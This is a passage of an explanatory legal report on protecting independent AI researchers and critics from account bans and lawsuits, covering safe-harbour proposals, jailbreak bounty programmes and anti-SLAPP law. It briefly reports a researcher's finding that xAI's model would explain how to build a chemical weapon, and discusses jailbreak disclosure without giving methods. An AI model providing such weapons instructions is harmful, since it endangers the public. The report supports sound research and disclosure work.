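Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, which makes the claim hard to check. In the case they do describe, an artist showed that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce copyrighted work, and Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist without warning or explanation. Such suspensions can cost hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and opening a new account is difficult because the company also blocks credit cards and email addresses.

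A company can also sue for breach of contract, but it normally has to prove a loss, and a few thousand extra questions cost it little. Some platforms avoid this problem by setting the damages in advance. Since 2024, X's terms have set a charge of $15,000 for every million posts that someone collects automatically in a day. X Corp. had already sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, partly for collecting posts in breach of X's terms.

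US law protects publishing test results more than it protects the testing itself. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids standard-form terms that forbid or penalize a customer's review or "performance assessment" of a product. A researcher could therefore argue that a chatbot's terms cannot stop them from publishing what they found. The act does not give them a right to test however they like or to keep their account.

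### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, forbids accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. Violating it can be a crime, and a company can also sue, though it usually must have lost at least $5,000 within a year. Companies used to argue that anyone who broke their terms of service had exceeded authorized access.

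The Supreme Court greatly weakened that argument in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Court ruled six to three that he had not broken the act, because people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a forbidden purpose.

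On this reasoning, a researcher who logs in to their own account and asks a chatbot a forbidden question probably doesn't break the act. The risk is much higher if they reach other users' conversations or the company's internal systems, and it also rises once the company has told them to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court for California held that a company acted without authorization when it kept collecting data after Facebook demanded in writing that it stop. A researcher who opens a new account under another name after a ban could face the same claim. *Van Buren* did not settle whether a written rule alone can put part of a computer off limits or whether the owner also needs a technical barrier.

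Collecting data from pages that anyone can view without logging in is safer under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Ninth Circuit held in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022) that this probably doesn't violate the act. But a trial judge later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, so researchers who comply with the act can still be liable for breach of contract.

In 2022, the Justice Department adopted a policy that federal prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. According to Longpre and colleagues, the policy covers people whose only aim is to find, study or fix a security weakness, who try to avoid harm, and who use what they learn mainly to promote security or safety. The policy does not stop a company from suing or a state from prosecuting.

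The policy may also leave out much AI research, because a chatbot that gives racist answers or bad medical advice doesn't necessarily have a security flaw. HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting flaws, asked the department to clarify this. HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

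A company can use an accusation of hacking to defend itself in court. Longpre and colleagues note that when *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI sought to have the case dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

### Copyright law's ban on bypassing protections

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film disc. Software is also copyrighted, so a researcher who broke through protections to inspect a model's code could face a claim even if they copied nothing.

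Every three years, the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions under copyright law on the Copyright Office's advice. One already covers good-faith security research. A 2023 petition asked for another to let researchers investigate bias in generative AI. Supporters of wider protection included the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* lists the chairman's request among the recommendations it draws on.

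In October 2024, the Copyright Office recommended against the exemption from section 1201. It reasoned that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from companies' terms and account bans, which an exemption would not remove. The same reasoning limits the damage of the refusal, because it suggests that prompting a model through its normal interface does not usually violate section 1201. The next round of exemptions is due in October 2027.

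### Evidence that researchers hold back

The legal risks are uncertain enough to change what people study. Longpre and colleagues, drawing on informal discussions among themselves and others who test AI models, report that some researchers waited to see what happened to those who went first. Others chose milder subjects or shared their findings only with close contacts. This is weak evidence of how common the problem is, since Longpre and colleagues were campaigning for a safe harbour and did not survey the field. But they point out that their sample left out people whom the risk had deterred completely.

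The researchers' choice of models is more persuasive evidence. Many worked on Meta's Llama 2, which they could run on their own computers without an account that a company could suspend. Longpre and colleagues say researchers would rather test products that already have millions of users, because the risks there are immediate. The paper also cites a 2023 Ars Technica report that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying X for fear that Elon Musk would sue them.

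### The 2024 safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for two voluntary commitments, one against lawsuits and one against account closures. Under the *legal safe harbour*, a company would promise to:

- bring and threaten no legal action over good-faith research that follows its published rules;
- treat the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and make no claim under section 1201;
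- waive any terms of use that would forbid the research;
- make known that the researcher acted in good faith if someone else sues them.

Under the *technical safe harbour*, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts. It would offer an independently reviewed access programme and a transparent appeals process, and restore accounts it had suspended by mistake. It would also promise not to limit research because the results might hurt its interests.

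Researchers would have to test only systems the rules cover and report flaws promptly. They would also have to keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and avoid disrupting the service. If they came across other people's private data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

The most important condition is that the company should not be the only judge of good faith. Meta and Anthropic both reserved "sole discretion" over that question in 2024. A company with that discretion could decide, after seeing a finding it disliked, that the researcher had never qualified for protection.

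A company's promise of safe harbour cannot excuse a crime. In some places it is illegal to make a model generate certain images, even to test whether it will, so Longpre and colleagues asked governments to provide guidelines and, where appropriate, their own safe harbour.

### Could malicious users hide behind a safe harbour?

Developers worry that a criminal whose account they close will claim to be a researcher. Under the proposal, protection depends on what people do, whether or not they call themselves researchers. Someone who uses a model to plan a fraud has reported no flaw to the company and has tried to cause harm, so they do not meet the conditions. The company could still sue them, and the police could still prosecute.

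This argument is convincing for the legal safe harbour but less so for the technical one. A court would apply the conditions afterwards, with the evidence in front of it, whereas a company has to decide quickly whether to leave a suspicious account open.

Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and give them traceable access keys, taking responsibility for any misuse. Meta has shared social media data through the University of Michigan in a similar way. They also suggest that the company could suspend a researcher's account first and then allow an appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer. Approval in advance protects the research from interruption, but it could exclude people without the right connections, especially if companies choose only a few partners. For tests involving weapons, suspending first seems the safer default,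 provided that appeals take days rather than months.

### One report for several companies

Even a researcher who is safe from reprisals may not know whom to tell. Competing models often share flaws, but researchers tend to report a flaw to one developer or to nobody. *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper summarized by Longpre and Appel, proposed a common reporting system. Researchers would fill in a standard report that describes the flaw, how to reproduce it and how often it appears. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would send the report to every affected company and publish it after a delay. Developers would pay rewards for reported flaws and protect researchers who followed the rules.

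Part of this system now exists. In July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre launched FLARE-AI, a free tool that prepares a single report for many recipients (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). Users must answer only six questions, but can answer up to 30 if they have more detail. At launch, the tool was a demonstration and delivered reports to only a few organizations.

Companies may not answer a report even when they receive it. Rich Barton-Cooper, who works on AI safety research, emailed xAI in October 2025 with evidence that its model would explain how to build a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. They suggest that companies may fear creating a record that later helps someone sue them for negligence.

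### What companies have agreed to

In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbour, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, but the 2025 paper found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

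In January, HackerOne (2026) published standard terms for AI research that are close to the 2024 proposal. Its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* covers any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", including those unrelated to security. A company that adopts it waives conflicting terms of service and promises not to sue or report the researcher. HackerOne says companies should not decide alone what counts as good faith, or withdraw protection afterwards. However, the AI terms apply only if a company chooses them, whereas the older terms for security research apply by default to new programmes. The statement also does not clearly promise to keep researchers' accounts open.

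Anthropic runs its security programme on HackerOne but uses its own, narrower wording. In its May 2026 policy, Anthropic promises not to sue over research that it considers, "in our sole determination", to be in good faith. Researchers had criticized the same kind of condition two years earlier. The policy excludes harmful model content and directs reports about it to an email address. GitHub, which hosts software code, promises in its own programme not to pursue researchers even for accidental violations.

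Developers handle some model flaws through separate programmes, many of which concern *jailbreaks*, ways to make a model produce material that its safeguards should block. The table draws on Anthropic's policy and on the comparison by Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

| Programme | Model flaws covered | Who can report | When they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, security | None | Anyone, with a few exceptions such as people under US sanctions | After written confirmation from Anthropic |
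| Anthropic, weapons-related jailbreaks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks | Cyberattack help from Claude Fable 5 | Anyone, without an NDA | After agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
| OpenAI, weapons-related jailbreaks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Only with OpenAI's consent |

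Secrecy makes sense while a dangerous flaw is unfixed, but it is much harder to justify once the company has fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements that keep prompts and harmful outputs secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They also want exceptions that let researchers tell governments and other affected developers. Anthropic's cyber programme, which pays no reward, already lets researchers warn other companies.

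In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a broader Safety Bug Bounty, mainly for problems with AI agents, leaks of company information and account abuse. The programme excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI may consider other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which took over xAI's models, exclude jailbreaks and model content from their programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

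### Data access in Europe and hacking law in Britain

US lawmakers have largely left it to companies to protect independent researchers. The whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 cover only employees. The EU has gone further for research on large platforms, where the main obstacle is often getting the data.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets *vetted researchers* request non-public data from the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers have been able to apply since October 2025. Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. Their project must concern systemic risks in the EU, and they must publish the results free of charge.

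A national regulator decides whether to approve a researcher's request for data, so the platform can't simply refuse a critic. The platform can ask the regulator to change the request if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. A separate rule covers data that is already public, and researchers at nonprofits can also use that rule. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

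This right applies to a chatbot only if the Commission has designated the service as a very large platform or search engine. ChatGPT's search feature had far more than 45 million monthly EU users in 2025, and the Commission was then considering whether to designate it. Even if it were designated, the right to access data would not permit researchers to test the model in ways that its terms forbid.

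Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorized access to a computer a crime and has no defence for research in the public interest. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a "statutory defence" for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, according to Computer Weekly. In May 2026 the government included reform of the act in its planned National Security Bill, The Record reported. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cybersecurity, told The Record that the proposal was "much narrower" than the safe harbour researchers had hoped for. A defence written for vulnerability research might also fail to cover research on harmful chatbot answers, the same gap as in the US Justice Department's policy.

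### Publishing a finding about dangerous medical advice

Suppose a researcher in California finds that a public chatbot sometimes recommends a dangerous dose of a common medicine, and wants to publish the finding. They used their own account and asked the questions an ordinary patient might ask. They probably did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or section 1201, and they may not have broken any of the company's terms.

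Gathering better evidence can increase a researcher's legal risk. Longpre and Appel recommend reporting how often a bad answer appears, which may mean asking the question hundreds of times. Using a script to do this through the public website could violate a ban on automated collection. The researcher could instead pay for the developer's programming interface, which is meant for automated use but may not behave exactly like the public chatbot.

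The researcher must then decide how to tell the company. OpenAI might accept the report under its Safety Bug Bounty if the problem had a specific fix. Anthropic would direct the report to its email address for model problems. The researcher should read the terms before submitting anything, because joining a programme with an NDA could mean giving up the right to publish. An ordinary email would not normally create a new duty of secrecy.

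If the company has adopted HackerOne's AI terms, the researcher has a much clearer promise that it won't sue, but only over research they report to the company. The promise also covers only that company's systems. If a pharmacy built its chatbot on another developer's model, the researcher would need to check both companies' terms.

A 90-day delay before publication would be hard to justify when an AI model gives a wrong dose. The delay is meant to give companies time to fix flaws that criminals could exploit, whereas a warning about a wrong dose mainly helps patients. A few days' notice would let the company correct the answer and point out any mistake in the test. The researcher should then publish the questions, the dates, the model version and the share of answers that were wrong. Accurate records are also the best defence if the company sues for defamation.

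The company might still close the account the day after publication. The researcher should save the records before publishing and get legal advice before opening another account. Without access, they may have to rely on other people to check whether the company has fixed the problem.

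## Anti-SLAPP laws in the United States, Europe and elsewhere

A researcher with accurate records has a good chance of winning a defamation case, but a full trial can cost more than a small nonprofit can pay. Anti-SLAPP laws let a court dismiss a weak suit over public speech before its most expensive stages. They help journalists, campaigners and outside researchers most, and are much less useful to former employees who signed confidentiality agreements, because the company's claim against them may have merit. The laws don't help people whose company fires them or takes them to private arbitration.

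### How a motion works in California

California's law, section 425.16 of the Code of Civil Procedure, dates from 1992. A defendant who thinks a suit targets their speech can file a *special motion to strike*, normally within 60 days of receiving the complaint. According to the law firm O’Melveny (2025), the court first considers whether the claim arises from protected conduct, then whether the claimant has established a probability of success.

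The defendant must first show that the suit is based on protected conduct, such as a complaint to a public authority or speech about a public issue. The claimant can't avoid this step by relabeling the claim. A suit for breach of contract can qualify if the alleged breach consisted of speaking.

The claimant must then produce evidence for each part of the claim. The judge does not decide which witnesses are telling the truth, so a claim needs only what California's Supreme Court calls "minimal merit" to survive. In a defamation suit, an AI developer would need some evidence that the critic's statement was false. A large developer would probably count as a public figure, so it would also need evidence that the critic knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility.

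Filing the motion pauses *discovery*, when each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath, unless the judge allows some of it for good cause. Discovery is often the most expensive part of a case before trial, and it can let a company read its critic's messages. A defendant who wins the motion recovers their legal fees, while a claimant who defeats it recovers them only if the motion was frivolous or meant to cause delay. In state court, either side can appeal the decision immediately.

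The law excludes some advertising, so it might not protect a developer that attacked a rival's safety record to sell its own model.

### Other states and the federal courts

At least a dozen states have adopted versions of the Uniform Public Expression Protection Act, a model statute that a national body of lawyers approved in 2020. It resembles California's law but pauses nearly the whole case, not only discovery, and requires judges to hear the anti-SLAPP motion within about 60 days. As of 2025, about a dozen other states, including Alabama and Wyoming, had no anti-SLAPP law. Critics sued in those states have to rely on ordinary motions to dismiss and normally pay their own lawyers even if they win.

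A company can often avoid anti-SLAPP laws by suing in federal court, which it can do if the two sides come from different states and the claim exceeds $75,000. In such cases, federal judges apply state law to the substance of the dispute but follow federal procedure. Appeals courts disagree about whether anti-SLAPP laws are substantive or procedural. The First Circuit, in New England, has applied Maine's law, and the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has long applied parts of California's. The Second, Fifth, Eleventh and D.C. Circuits have each refused to apply a state or local anti-SLAPP law.

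Even in the Ninth Circuit, defendants get less from the law in federal court than in state court. Federal judges there generally allow discovery if the motion disputes the facts. In *Gopher Media LLC v. Melone* (October 2025), the Ninth Circuit also ended the right to appeal immediately when a judge denies the motion. The court considered such a decision too closely tied to the merits for a separate appeal, according to the law firm Saul Ewing. *No Fast SLAPP for This Gopher*, by Ball, Melcher and colleagues, explains that a defendant who loses the motion must now wait for the final judgment or get special permission to appeal sooner. Defendants who wait will have paid for the discovery, and perhaps the trial, that the motion would have avoided.

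Jenner & Block's *An Erie October Surprise* notes that the Second and Tenth Circuits, like the Ninth, do not allow immediate appeals when an anti-SLAPP motion is denied, while the First, Fifth and Federal Circuits have allowed them in at least some cases. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether California's law applies in federal court at all, and the judges who wrote separately disagreed about it. *Ninth Circuit Removes Right to Immediate Appeal From Denials of California Anti-SLAPP* (Turner, Laidman and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the law's use in federal cases as safe only "for now".

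A federal anti-SLAPP statute would settle most of these questions, but Congress has never passed a general one. Members of both parties introduced the Free Speech Protection Act in December 2024, and it lapsed a month later when that Congress ended.

### X's suit over collected posts

X Corp.'s suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) is the closest case so far to a dispute over independent testing of an AI product. CCDH used a free tool to collect posts from ten accounts that Elon Musk restored after buying Twitter. In February 2023, CCDH reported that those accounts could earn the company up to $19 million a year from advertising.

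X sued that July, claiming that the group's reports had cost it at least tens of millions of dollars. It said at least eight advertisers had paused their spending and at least five more had put planned campaigns on hold. X sued over the way CCDH had obtained its data, not for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false. The group had accepted terms of service in 2019 that banned *scraping*, the automatic collection of data from a website. X also alleged that CCDH had borrowed another organization's login to Brandwatch, a service that analyses social media posts.

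Judge Charles Breyer wrote that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech" and was not persuaded that it was about data security (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting CCDH Motion to Dismiss and Strike*, 2024).

The law professor Eric Goldman explains the court's reasoning in *Court Says Twitter Misused Litigation to Punish Defendants for Their Speech*. The first step was satisfied because gathering the data counted as part of CCDH's speech, and X's claimed losses depended entirely on what the group had published. At the second step, X could not connect those losses to the breach of its terms of service. CCDH had collected 9,615 public posts using the platform's own search function, and X would have lost no advertisers if the group had published nothing. CCDH also could not have foreseen such losses when it accepted the terms, more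 than three years before Musk took over.

X asked to amend its complaint to claim the cost of responding to the scraping. The judge refused, partly because he was concerned that X wanted to make CCDH spend more on its defence.

California's anti-SLAPP law does not apply to federal claims, so the judge considered X's claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act separately. He dismissed it because the company's investigation costs were not the kind of technological harm the act covers.

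Other judges might not follow the contract ruling. Goldman welcomed the result but said the decision "felt like a one-off", and thought the judge might have confused whether a breach caused harm with how to calculate the damages. The ruling also does not give researchers a right to scrape. According to Gurakar, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, had argued that the ban on scraping was against the public interest and should be void, but the contract claim failed because X had no losses it could recover.

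X has since tried to remove that weakness with its fixed charge for collecting posts in bulk, though CCDH collected far too few to incur it. An AI developer could set a similar charge that applies after far fewer automated questions to its chatbot, but a court might refuse to enforce a charge far above any likely loss.

X appealed. At a hearing around the end of September 2026, one Ninth Circuit judge questioned X's claim for contract damages, and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information (Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

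### X's suits against Media Matters

X has done better against Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog. In November 2023 the group published an article claiming that X had placed advertisements for major brands next to pro-Nazi posts. According to the Ninth Circuit (2025), X and its foreign subsidiaries sued in the United States, Ireland and Singapore.

X filed its American suit in a federal court in Texas. Texas has an anti-SLAPP law, but the Fifth Circuit held in *Klocke v. Watson* (2019) that it does not apply in federal court. Media Matters could therefore file only ordinary motions to dismiss, and the judge let the case continue in August 2024 (Hetzner, 2024, *Texas judge who owns Tesla stock rules Elon Musk can take media*). In April 2026 he ordered the group to give X its employee lists and information about its editorial process (Brewer, 2026, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give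 X Its Employee Lists*). In a California state court, a motion to strike would normally have paused such demands until the judge had assessed whether the claim had any merit.

Media Matters later tried to enforce X's terms of service, which require users to bring disputes in California. A federal judge there agreed in April 2025 that all the suits belonged in California, and ordered X to stop the Irish case. He let the Singapore case continue because both sides had already made substantive arguments there. MediaPost's *Media Matters Must Face Musk Suit In Ireland, Court Rules* reports that the Ninth Circuit lifted the order in December, ruling that Media Matters had given up its right to object by waiting too long. The group had fought the Irish case for more than a year before raising the point. It says it has spent millions of dollars on the litigation (Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With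 International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025)).

A California judge might have found some merit in X's case against Media Matters, which alleges that the group contrived the conditions that produced the advertisements and then presented the result as typical. AI developers could make the same complaint about a test that used unusual prompts to get a dangerous answer. Researchers can prepare for this complaint by publishing their prompts and reporting how often the answer appeared.

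### The executive and the journalist

Maury Blackman was chief executive of Premise Data, a surveillance company with US government contracts. San Francisco police arrested him in December 2021 on suspicion of felony domestic violence, but prosecutors filed no charges and a court sealed the record. The police later released their report to someone anyway. An anonymous source sent it to Jack Poulson, an independent journalist who covers surveillance companies, and he published it in his newsletter.

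Blackman sued Poulson, Poulson's nonprofit and Substack, which hosts the newsletter, on 15 grounds, including invasion of privacy. In February 2025 the trial judge struck out the whole suit. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, reports that the judge treated a public newsletter with at least 3,000 subscribers as a public forum. EFF asked the appeals court to uphold that ruling, arguing that the public has an interest in knowing about "the people their government is doing business with".

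On September 29, 2026, the California Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal and the award of legal fees in *Blackman v. Substack*. The court held that the First Amendment protects publishing lawfully obtained, truthful information of public significance, even if a statute had sealed the record. Federal law separately protected Substack as the host. The court certified its opinion for publication, so other defendants in California can rely on it.

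Substack says it will recover $240,000 in legal fees (Substack's *A CEO tried to bully a journalist into silence. He failed* (2026)), a large sum for a case that ended before discovery had properly begun. A freelance reporter without a supportive host would have had to find lawyers willing to wait for payment. Hosts may also become more cautious in federal cases, because in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that platforms can't immediately appeal when a judge refuses them immunity for what their users post (Cope's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026)).

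### What decided these cases

The choice of court mattered at least as much as the facts. CCDH won its first ruling within eight months of X's complaint. Media Matters, which had also published research that drove away advertisers, was still handing over internal documents after more than two years. An AI developer that wanted to exhaust a critic would look for a federal court in a circuit that doesn't apply state anti-SLAPP laws. The developer would need some connection to that place, and a defendant with no links there can challenge the court's jurisdiction.

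In the California cases, the judges focused on what caused the claimed harm rather than on the legal label given to the claim. X called its claim a breach of contract and Blackman relied on rules about sealed records, but both were complaining about what people learned from a publication. X also never tried to prove in court that the CCDH reports were false, and the court in Blackman's case treated Poulson's report as truthful.

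Unlike an AI company's former employee, neither CCDH nor Poulson had agreed with the claimant to keep the information secret. Poulson received a document from someone else, and CCDH had agreed only to standard terms about how to collect data.

### When a developer sues its former engineer

Suppose the engineer in the test case has left the company and given the dangerous test result to a reporter. The developer sues in a California state court for breach of the confidentiality agreement, and the engineer files a motion to strike.

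The engineer should pass the first step, because telling a reporter about a dangerous product is speech on a public issue. The second step is much harder, because the developer has a signed contract and probably a computer log showing that the engineer copied the file. If the developer can also show a loss, the claim has the minimal merit it needs. In *Navellier v. Sletten* (2002), California's Supreme Court accepted that the anti-SLAPP law can cover contract claims, but warned that someone who has validly agreed not to speak has in effect waived the law's protection.

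The engineer's best response is to dispute whether the contract is valid and what the company lost. In version A, where the published safety report conceals the result, the engineer can argue that public policy bars a company from using a contract to hide a false statement about safety. They have no comparable argument in version B, where the company has broken no rule.

The engineer could use the CCDH ruling to dispute the developer's losses. If customers left only because they learned that the model was dangerous, the developer's complaint is really about its reputation. But if the document also showed competitors how the model works, the loss comes from disclosing the secret itself. The ruling would help even less against a non-disparagement clause, because both sides would expect a breach to damage the company's reputation. A clause that fixes a sum for each breach, like the $50,000 that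 Meta is seeking from Sarah Wynn-Williams, could spare the company from having to prove a loss.

The table shows how California's law deals with other steps the developer might take.

| Developer's action | Can the engineer use a motion to strike? |
|---|---|
| Sues for defamation | Yes, with a good chance of success if the criticism was accurate |
| Sues over a confidential report to the Attorney General | Yes, and the federal trade-secret immunity may also defeat part of the claim |
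| Adds a federal trade-secret claim | Not against that claim, which also lets the company sue in federal court |
| Starts private arbitration | No, because the law covers only claims made in court |
| Dismisses the engineer or cancels shares | No, because the company has not sued anyone |

A motion to strike is a defence, so an engineer who wants a job or shares back has to bring a claim under employment or contract law. The company might then file an anti-SLAPP motion. In *Wilson v. Cable News Network* (2019), a producer said CNN had dismissed him because of his race and his complaints about discrimination, while CNN said he had plagiarized. California's Supreme Court held that the anti-SLAPP law could apply to the dismissal, because a news organization's control over plagiarism is part of its speech. The court did not apply this reasoning to CNN's decisions about promotions and assignments.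 Most decisions to dismiss a safety engineer should likewise fall outside the law, but a developer might try CNN's argument against someone who wrote its public safety reports.

### The EU directive

The European Union adopted an anti-SLAPP law, Directive 2024/1069, in April 2024. Campaigners call it "Daphne's Law" after Daphne Caruana Galizia, a Maltese journalist who was facing more than 40 defamation suits when a car bomb killed her in 2017.

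The directive covers civil and commercial cases with "cross-border implications". A case counts as cross-border unless both parties are based in the court's country and everything else relevant is there too. An American developer's suit in Paris against a French researcher would therefore be covered, but a French developer's suit against the same researcher might not be. The directive also excludes arbitration and criminal proceedings, as van Houtert and Pasqua (2026) note in *Challenges in the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions at the 7 May 2026 Deadline*. Defamation is still a crime in many member states, so a company could file a criminal complaint instead of a lawsuit.

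A defendant can ask the court to dismiss a "manifestly unfounded" claim as early as possible, and the claimant then has to substantiate the claim. eucrim's *Anti-SLAPP Directive Published* (2024) describes the other safeguards. A court can make the claimant set aside money for the defendant's costs and possible damages. If it finds the proceedings abusive, it can order the claimant to pay all the defendant's legal costs, unless they are excessive, and impose a penalty.

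The directive's "manifestly unfounded" test is harder for a defendant to meet than California's. Van Houtert and Pasqua report doubts about how often early dismissal will succeed, because courts apply that phrase strictly. A developer with an arguable contract claim could probably get past this stage even if it sued mainly to silence someone. The directive's signs of abuse, such as excessive demands and several suits over the same matter, would then matter mainly for costs and penalties. An engineer covered by the EU's whistleblower rules would do better to rely on the immunity from liability those rules give for a protected disclosure, which can defeat even an otherwise sound claim.

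The directive also protects against suits filed outside Europe. If a developer won an abusive or manifestly unfounded case in California against a journalist who lives in Paris, French courts would have to refuse to enforce the judgment. The journalist could also sue the developer in Paris for the cost of defending the American case and any damage it caused. These protections could help European critics of American AI companies, but national versions differ. The Dutch and Romanian drafts lacked the rule that lets the victim sue at home. Slovenia's law provides only for damages, and Lithuania makes the victim wait until the foreign judgment is final.

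Member states had until May 7, 2026 to put the directive into national law, except Denmark, which has an opt-out. Most missed the deadline. *Status of the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions at the 7 May 2026 Deadline* (van Houtert and Pasqua, 2026) lists seven countries with final laws: Cyprus, France, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia and Sweden. At least five of those laws were in force by the deadline. In June Poland's president approved a law that also covers purely domestic suits. The International Press Institute recommends it as a model in its statement *EU* (2026).

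On July 15 the European Commission opened proceedings over transposition of the Anti-SLAPP Directive against 14 countries, including Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands and Ireland, and gave them two months to reply (EAPIL's *Commission Opens Infringement Proceedings Over Anti-SLAPP Directive Transposition* (2026)). If their answers are unsatisfactory, the Commission can issue a formal opinion and eventually take the countries to the EU's Court of Justice.

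Ireland's delay matters especially for AI because many American technology companies have their European headquarters there. X's Irish suit against Media Matters is the kind of cross-border case the directive is meant for. Ireland passed a law in 2026 that introduced early dismissal for defamation suits, but that part had not taken effect by May. A second bill, still a draft in May, would cover privacy and data-protection claims. In countries that haven't fully implemented the directive, judges must interpret existing rules in line with it as far as they can, but they can't create a new procedure.

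### Britain and Ontario

Britain's anti-SLAPP law is much narrower than the EU directive. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, which applies in England and Wales, covers only disclosures about economic crime, such as fraud, bribery or money laundering. It also requires that the claimant's conduct restrict the defendant's freedom of speech and be intended to cause the defendant more distress, expense or inconvenience than ordinary litigation would. A court can then strike out the claim unless the claimant shows that it is more likely than not to succeed at trial. The act leaves the detailed procedure to court rules.

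The act requires claimants to show that they are likely to succeed, a stricter test than California's minimal merit standard, but few AI disputes would reach that test because the act covers only speech about economic crime. In version A, an engineer in London could argue that the company committed fraud by hiding the result from investors or customers. In version B there is no economic crime to disclose, so the act does not apply, although British whistleblower law may still protect the engineer from retaliation for the same disclosure. A broader bill, covering speech on any matter of public interest, had government support but lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election.

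Ontario's statute fits the engineer's problem better. Under section 137.1 of its Courts of Justice Act, in force since 2015, the defendant must first show that the case arises from expression on a matter of public interest. The claimant must then show grounds to believe that the claim has substantial merit and that the defendant has no valid defence. The claimant must also show that the harm it has suffered, or is likely to suffer, is serious enough to outweigh the public interest in protecting the expression. The rest of the case is paused until the judge decides, and a successful defendant normally recovers all their legal costs.

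In the leading case, *1704604 Ontario Ltd. v. Pointes Protection Association* (2020), the Supreme Court of Canada dismissed a developer's $6 million suit for breach of contract. The developer was planning a housing estate near wetlands in Sault Ste. Marie and had settled a dispute with a residents' group, which agreed to limits on its opposition. It sued after the group's president told a planning tribunal that the project would damage the environment. The court found that the agreement did not forbid the testimony, and that the public interest in hearing it outweighed any harm to the developer.

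This final weighing, which California's law lacks, could help an AI engineer in version B even if the confidentiality agreement was valid and the engineer clearly broke it. The judge would weigh the developer's loss against the public's gain. The engineer would have a good chance of getting the case dismissed after disclosing a short description of a dangerous test, but not after disclosing a full copy of the model's training methods.

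### The objection from claimants

People and companies with sound claims over speech object that early dismissal can defeat those claims before the evidence is in. The pause on discovery is the most serious problem, because someone defamed by a newspaper may need its internal messages to prove that the editors knew the story was false, but must respond to the motion before they can request those messages. The risk of paying the other side's lawyers may also deter people of modest means, especially if the defendant is a large company.

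Some courts have agreed that an anti-SLAPP law can restrict plaintiffs' rights too much. Washington's Supreme Court struck down the state's anti-SLAPP statute in 2015 because it made judges weigh disputed evidence, which is a jury's job. Washington later adopted the model act, which avoids this problem. Van Houtert and Pasqua raise a similar concern about Sweden, where a court can decide immediately without a hearing.

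A test like California's mostly answers the objection. The claimant needs some evidence but does not have to convince the judge that it is true, and the judge can allow specific discovery if the claimant shows good cause. In federal courts in the Ninth Circuit, defendants can also no longer delay a sound claim by immediately appealing the denial of a hopeless motion.

The objection is particularly weak when an AI developer sues an engineer over a leak. The company already has the contract, the access records and its own estimate of the loss, so the pause on discovery hinders it little. It may want to learn who helped the engineer, but it does not need this to show that its contract claim has merit.

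Ontario's approach carries a greater risk for claimants, because a judge can stop a claim that would have won at trial. Developers would also be less sure in advance which secrets a court would protect. Lawmakers could limit that uncertainty by allowing the final weighing only if the speaker reasonably believed there was a serious danger and revealed no more than necessary to explain it. A developer could still go to trial over the loss of valuable technical secrets, but not if its only loss was embarrassment over a dangerous model.

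## Subpoenas, confidential sources and leaked documents

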